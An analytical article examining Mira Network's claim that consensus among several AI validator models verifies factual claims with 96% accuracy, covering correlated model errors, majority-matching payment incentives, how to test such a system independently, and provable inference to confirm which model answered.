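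*Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026) tested every combination of six open models as a panel that had to agree unanimously to accept an answer. The panels judged 492 AI-written database queries, which the researchers ran on ten test databases to establish which were correct. Some single judges accepted more than 60% of the wrong queries. Five-member panels accepted few wrong queries but also rejected more of the correct ones, the same trade-off as in Naik's experiment. Panels of the same size differed considerably depending on their members, so a result for one set of three models is weak evidence about another.

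### Votes and outside evidence

A search result or a database record can correct a mistake that every validator shares, which more votes from the same models can't do. In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) split AI-written text into single facts, much as Mira does, but then checked each fact against a reliable source for its subject. Even the best of 14 models got up to 86% of its facts wrong in some subjects. By their classification, some errors come from misremembering correct training text, some are pure invention, and others repeat something false in the training text. Models trained on the same web pages are likely to share errors of the last kind, so voting is less likely to catch them.

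Researchers have tried both approaches in forecasting. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) describes an experiment in which the median forecast of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people, though on only 31 questions. Another system he describes came close to human accuracy by using web search instead of combining forecasts. Combining forecasts can help by averaging out the models' individual quirks, and search can help by supplying facts that none of them had.

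Search can also produce shared errors, since validators that all retrieve the same mistaken page will agree on the mistake. But it leaves a source that a person can inspect. A customer who doubts a verdict would learn more from a link to that source than from a Mira certificate, which records that validators agreed.

### Many operators, few models

Decentralisation protects customers from a dishonest operator, because no single company can fake the result. It doesn't make the models more independent. If a hundred operators run the same model, they mostly repeat its mistakes. Liu measured an error correlation of 0.68 between repeated samples from one model, which makes a hundred votes equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Models from different developers had a lower correlation of 0.47, but that still limits a panel to the equivalent of about two independent votes, however many models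 it has.

Payment for matching the majority could make this worse. The idea goes back to SchellingCoin, a proposal by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. *Accord* (2026) expresses it as a formula in which a voter with stake *h* gains δ*h* for voting with the majority and loses δ*h* for voting against it, where δ is a fixed rate. Each voter therefore does best by giving the answer it expects from the others. *Accord* argues that for objective questions this leads everyone to the truth, because the truth is the one answer that people can expect others to give without consulting them. *InfiCoEvalChain* (2026) makes the same assumption for a network that evaluates language models.

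The argument works when the truth is easy to find, such as yesterday's closing price of a share. It fails when the claim is a popular misconception. Suppose an operator is sure that a claim is false but thinks there is an 80% chance that the majority will call it true. Voting "false" then has an expected result of 0.2δ*h* − 0.8δ*h*, a loss of 0.6δ*h*, while voting "true" has an expected gain of 0.6δ*h*. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that models were better at predicting what other models would say than at identifying the truth, so models are well suited to voting with the expected majority even when it is wrong.

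Over time, such payments would also favour common models over unusual ones. An operator whose model is right when most others are wrong loses money on the claims where its vote is most valuable, and could stop the losses by switching to the model everyone else runs. The payment rule creates this incentive, but nobody has published data on whether operators on Mira's network act on it.

Mira responds to doubts about its validators by combining diverse models with financial penalties, which blocmates and CoinDesk present as a deterrent to guessing. The penalties work well against laziness and isolated cheating, because both produce answers that stand out. They don't catch a mistake that most validators share, because the wrong answer matches the majority.

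Using diverse models reduces shared mistakes, but only partly. Binance TH says that combining the results of several nodes reduces bias, and Liu's finding of lower correlation between models from different developers supports this. Li and colleagues found that replacing at most two of a panel's strongest but most redundant members with weaker, less similar models increased its diversity by 25% to 56% and its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, which doubled the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised the majority's accuracy from 90% to 91.5%. However, three of the leading models alone had reached 93.3%. To benefit from diversity, Mira would have to choose models whose mistakes differ, but its operators have little reason to do this because they are paid to match one another.

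A network could reward accuracy more directly by hiding claims with known answers among its customers' requests and paying operators for getting those right. An operator with an unusual but accurate model would then earn more than one that followed the majority. Someone outside the vote would have to establish the answers first, and keep adding new ones so that operators couldn't learn to recognise them.

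## How to test the claims independently

Anyone with an account can also test Verify's accuracy without Mira's help by submitting claims they have already fact-checked and counting how many verdicts are correct. The value of the result depends largely on decisions the tester makes before submitting the first claim.

### Fixing the claim in advance

The claim of "96% accuracy" is hard to refute because nobody has said what would count against it. A testable version specifies the metric, the subject, the acceptance rule and the version of the system, for example: "With three validators required to agree, at least 95% of the English-language claims about law and history that Verify accepts in the first week of March 2027 are correct, and it accepts at least half of the claims submitted." The tester should publish this sentence beforehand, along with a rule for awkward cases such as requests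 that time out, because settling them afterwards can shift the result without the tester noticing. The simplest rule is to count timeouts as rejections.

Measured accuracy also depends on whether the test scores individual claims or whole answers. If each claim in a ten-claim answer independently has a 96% chance of being correct, the whole answer has only a 66% chance of being correct. A customer who publishes whole answers needs the per-answer figure.

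Mira could also change its validators during the test. A tester could detect this by sending the same 50 claims every day and checking whether the verdicts differ more between days than between two runs on the same day.

### Choosing the claims to check

Testing on real customer requests is the best way to measure the accuracy customers get, but only Mira has those requests. Anyone can write new questions, which no model has seen in training. A good test uses new questions and adds customer requests if Mira shares them.

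Some of the fresh claims should be too recent or too obscure for the validators to know, such as a claim about who won last week's council election in a small town. Validators without search can't know the winner, so they should reject the claim. Naik writes that consensus "can handle novel or emerging information" if the validators are capable enough, but he reports no results for such questions. The set should also contain questions with no correct option, because Naik noticed that his validators still picked an answer to such questions.

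If a tester reuses published questions, the models may have memorised the answers, and their scores will drop on new ones. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a factual recall test from the AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, has both public and private questions. Across 86 models, average scores on the two sets differed by 0.2 points, so memorisation was not a serious problem on this test.

### Establishing the correct answers

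At least two people should check each claim against sources, without seeing the system's verdict or each other's answers. The tester should report how often they agreed before discussing their answers.

Annotators need practice to agree well. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) had three annotators decide whether sentences contained a factual claim, which is easier than deciding whether a claim is true. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they started practising at 0.44 and had reached 0.72 by the last round.

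Even a low rate of labelling errors distorts the results considerably when precision is high. If the experts mislabel 2% of claims at random, a checker with a true precision of 96% will appear to have about 94%, and a perfect one will appear to have 98%. Correcting only the labels that contradict the validators can only raise the system's score, so the tester should also recheck an equally large random sample of labels that agree with them.

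### Testing how the software splits a text

If the software drops a false detail when it splits a text, that detail never reaches the validators, so they can't catch it. Metropolitansky and Larson measured such losses in 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot. They compared their splitting method, Claimify, with three others, including SAFE, which builds on the splitting instructions of FActScore, a method from 2023. All four ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, so newer models may do better.

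| Method | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable details kept | Claims whose verdict changed for lack of context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 11.5–12.5% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 12.5–13.0% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 13.0–13.5% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 11.9–12.6% |

The last column gives a range because the researchers used two search engines to find evidence. Even with the best method, missing context changed the verdict on about one claim in eight. Their example is a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. The extracted claim, "John Smith supports government regulations", is understandable on its own, but a fact-checker might find him opposing regulations on another subject and mark the claim false.

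This kind of error is easy to miss. *TriQua* (2026) has an AI judge read only the extracted fact and look for words such as "he" or "this" that refer to something outside it. This first screen takes little effort, but the John Smith claim would pass it. Metropolitansky and Larson instead add all the missing context, check both versions and see whether the verdict changes.

Lost details also lower the catch rate for whole texts. Suppose the validators catch 90.5% of the false claims they see, as in Naik's experiment, and the software loses true and false details equally often. The system would then catch 79% of the false details in a text at Claimify's rate of loss and 51% at VeriScore's.

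Mira has published no such scores, but outsiders can measure the effect because Verify does its own splitting. They could submit a set of paragraphs with known errors, then submit the same content split by hand into single claims. If Verify catches more errors the second time, its splitting is probably at fault. *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that treating everything in a text as checkable can penalise a model unfairly, so the tester should set aside opinions and hypothetical examples before seeing any verdicts and report how many there were.

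### Reporting precision with the other three rates

A tester should report all four rates, because precision changes with base accuracy even when the checker stays the same. With the 90.5% catch rate and 24.6% false rejection rate from Naik's experiment, the results would be as follows.

| Base accuracy | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 77% | 29% |
| 50% | 89% | 42% |
| 73% | 96% | 58% |
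| 95% | 99% | 72% |

A company could therefore advertise the same checker with any figure from 77% to 99%. A more stable measure is the factor by which acceptance multiplies the odds that an item is correct, which equals (1 − false rejection rate) / (1 − catch rate). In Naik's experiment, this was 0.754 / 0.095, or about 8, and the odds rose from 2.7 to 1 before checking to 21.5 to 1 among the accepted questions. But this estimate rests on only 21 wrong questions. The 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 71% to 97%, so even with the false rejection rate held fixed, the factor could be anywhere from under 3 to nearly 30.

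A test needs to report the false rejection rate (the share of true claims the validators reject) alongside the catch rate (the share of false claims they reject). If three validators each tossed a coin to decide whether a claim was true, and a claim passed only when all three said "true", one claim in eight would pass. They would reject 87.5% of false claims, almost as many as Naik's validators did, but they would also reject 87.5% of true claims, so their votes would carry no information.

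### How many claims are enough

For a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus *d* around a precision of *p*, a tester needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

accepted claims. To measure 96% to within one point, that is about 1,475. At Naik's coverage of 58%, the tester would have to submit about 2,560 claims to get them.

The formula assumes the claims are independent, but claims from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. If each answer contributes *m* accepted claims and the correlation between them is ρ, the required number of claims grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With ten claims per answer and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, which raises the requirement to about 4,130 accepted claims from 413 answers. A tester who ignores this correlation will report an interval that is too narrow. Taking one claim from each answer avoids the problem.

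Mira's fees would be a small part of the cost. Mira Network allows 60 requests a minute and 1,000 a day, so testing 2,560 claims would take three days. At one to ten cents each, they would cost between $26 and $256. Finding the correct answers would cost far more, because two people spending ten minutes each on every claim would need about 850 hours in total. Accepting a margin of error of three percentage points instead of one would cut the test to 164 accepted claims, which means about 285 submitted and 95 hours of work, and would still be enough to distinguish 96% accuracy from 90%.

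The catch rate may need a larger sample than precision does. Measuring a catch rate of 90% to within three percentage points takes about 384 wrong claims. A generator with 73% accuracy produces that many in about 1,430 claims, but one with 95% accuracy needs about 7,700. Testers can save work by including extra claims from hard subjects, as long as they report those separately or weight them back to their normal share.

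### Letting a model grade the results

Using a language model as the judge would save most of those hours, but its mistakes distort the score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how to correct for them. People first grade a smaller sample, called a calibration set, to find how often the judge passes correct answers (*q*₁) and fails wrong ones (*q*₀). If the judge passes a share *p* of all the answers in the test, the estimate of the true share is

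(*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

In one example, a judge passes 90% of correct answers and fails 70% of wrong ones. It overstates accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it above that. If Mira raised true accuracy from 73% to 96%, the measured rise would be from 74% to 88%. A formula that corrects for the judge's error rates recovers the true figures.

The correction assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on the claims under test as on the calibration set. This assumption will probably fail when testing a vote, because a false claim that three validators accepted is likely to fool a fourth model too. Suppose the true precision is 90%, and the judge from the example passes 80% of the false claims that got through the vote, rather than the usual 30%. It will pass 89% of the accepted claims, and the corrected estimate of precision will be 98%. Testers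 can avoid this by having people grade a sample of accepted claims and calibrating the judge on those alone. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) similarly warns against sharing one calibration set across several models without justification.

A mediocre judge may not reduce the human grading needed. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, measuring a precision of 96% to within one point would require about 10,000 human-graded claims with the judge from their example, compared with 1,475 if people graded the claims without a judge. A judge that passes 99% of correct claims and fails 90% of wrong ones would require about 560.

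### Choosing fair baselines

A fair comparison would let the baselines reject claims too. If Mira accepts 58% of the claims, each baseline should also accept only the 58% it is most confident about, at a similar price.

The test should compare Mira's consensus with the best single validator, which Naik's results don't include. The tester should choose that validator using separate claims, since the top scorer on the test itself will partly have been lucky. Asking one model three times would show whether using different models helps, and costs about the same as asking three models once. Testing one model with web search would show whether the money is better spent on finding evidence than on collecting more votes.

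The last baseline is a current model that may decline to answer. AA-Omniscience measures how often models guess when they don't know. Artificial Analysis calls this the hallucination rate and calculates it by dividing wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, including refusals. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. The lowest rates on the benchmark's own page are 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

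These differences are large enough to make Mira's "70–75% baseline of current AI systems" meaningless. Two models could each answer 60% of a set of questions correctly. If the first guessed wrongly on 59% of the remaining questions, the second guessed wrongly on 4%, and both declined to answer the others, 72% of the first model's answers would be correct, compared with 97% of the second's. So a difference as large as the one Mira advertises can arise between two single models with equal knowledge because one declines to answer more often.

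Carbon's published results come close to Naik's. Its hallucination rate and its net score of 54 (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. A single model, without a vote, therefore reached a precision of about 93% at a coverage of 63%. The questions were different, so this doesn't show which method is better, but it gives a baseline for Mira to beat. When Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) came out in late October, Google was offering Carbon only to selected users, so the test should also include a model that any customer can buy.

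Baselines also go out of date, and Naik's 73.1% is from 2024. In November 2025, even the best models scored slightly above 0 on this test (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Carbon reached 54 within a year, even though Artificial Analysis had meanwhile removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores.

The benchmark should match the claim. AA-Omniscience tests what models remember, which suits claims about short factual questions. For legal work, Artificial Analysis runs a version of a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey, with 120 private tasks in 24 areas of practice. It checks each document against the sources and gives no credit to any that contains a material hallucination, however good the rest is. A tool like Mira Proof would need this kind of test.

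### What Mira would have to release

Outsiders can test Verify as it is now, but they can't check Mira's past figures without its data.

| Data | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|
| Questions, original answers and the claims split from them | Whether splitting lost or changed anything |
| Every validator's vote, with the order of the options | How other voting rules would have done, and how often validators shared a mistake |
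| Model versions, instructions and dates | Whether the same set-up gives the same result again |
| Rejected items | Coverage, catch rate and false rejection rate |
| Each expert's judgement and sources | Whether the correct answers really are correct |

The 78 questions, 234 votes and experts' notes from Naik's experiment would fit in one spreadsheet. Publishing them would not require Mira to expose any customer's text.

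Some of the network's data may already be public. In a March 2025 press release, Mira Network announced an explorer, a website for browsing the blockchain, where "all AI inferences are recorded as transparent, verifiable events". If those events include the text of each claim and every vote, outsiders could check a random sample. Mira Network didn't specify in the release what an event contains or whether rejected claims are recorded. Verify's interface has no listed function for retrieving past votes or rejections, so testers using it can count only those that result from their own requests.

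### Proof of which model answered

Even with full records, outsiders would have to trust that each operator ran the model it named. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a way to check this. The provider publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Each reply then comes with a cryptographic proof that those weights produced it, and the proof doesn't reveal the weights.

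The prototype, FlashProve, is much faster than an earlier proof system but still too slow for routine use. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for the same model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve needs about nine seconds. But *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it takes 72 to 94 times as much computation as running the model normally, and that the developers don't promise that the paper, the formally checked protocol and the running code all match.

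With such proofs, a Mira operator could no longer save money by secretly running a smaller model, and a tester could confirm that customers get the same validators that were tested. The proofs would be harder to arrange for closed models such as GPT or Claude. Operators don't have those weights, so OpenAI or Anthropic would have to supply the proofs.

A valid proof rules out a substituted model, but it doesn't make the answer true. If three validators have all learned the same wrong date, each can return that date with a valid proof attached. Measuring how often the model is wrong requires comparing its answers with ground truth.
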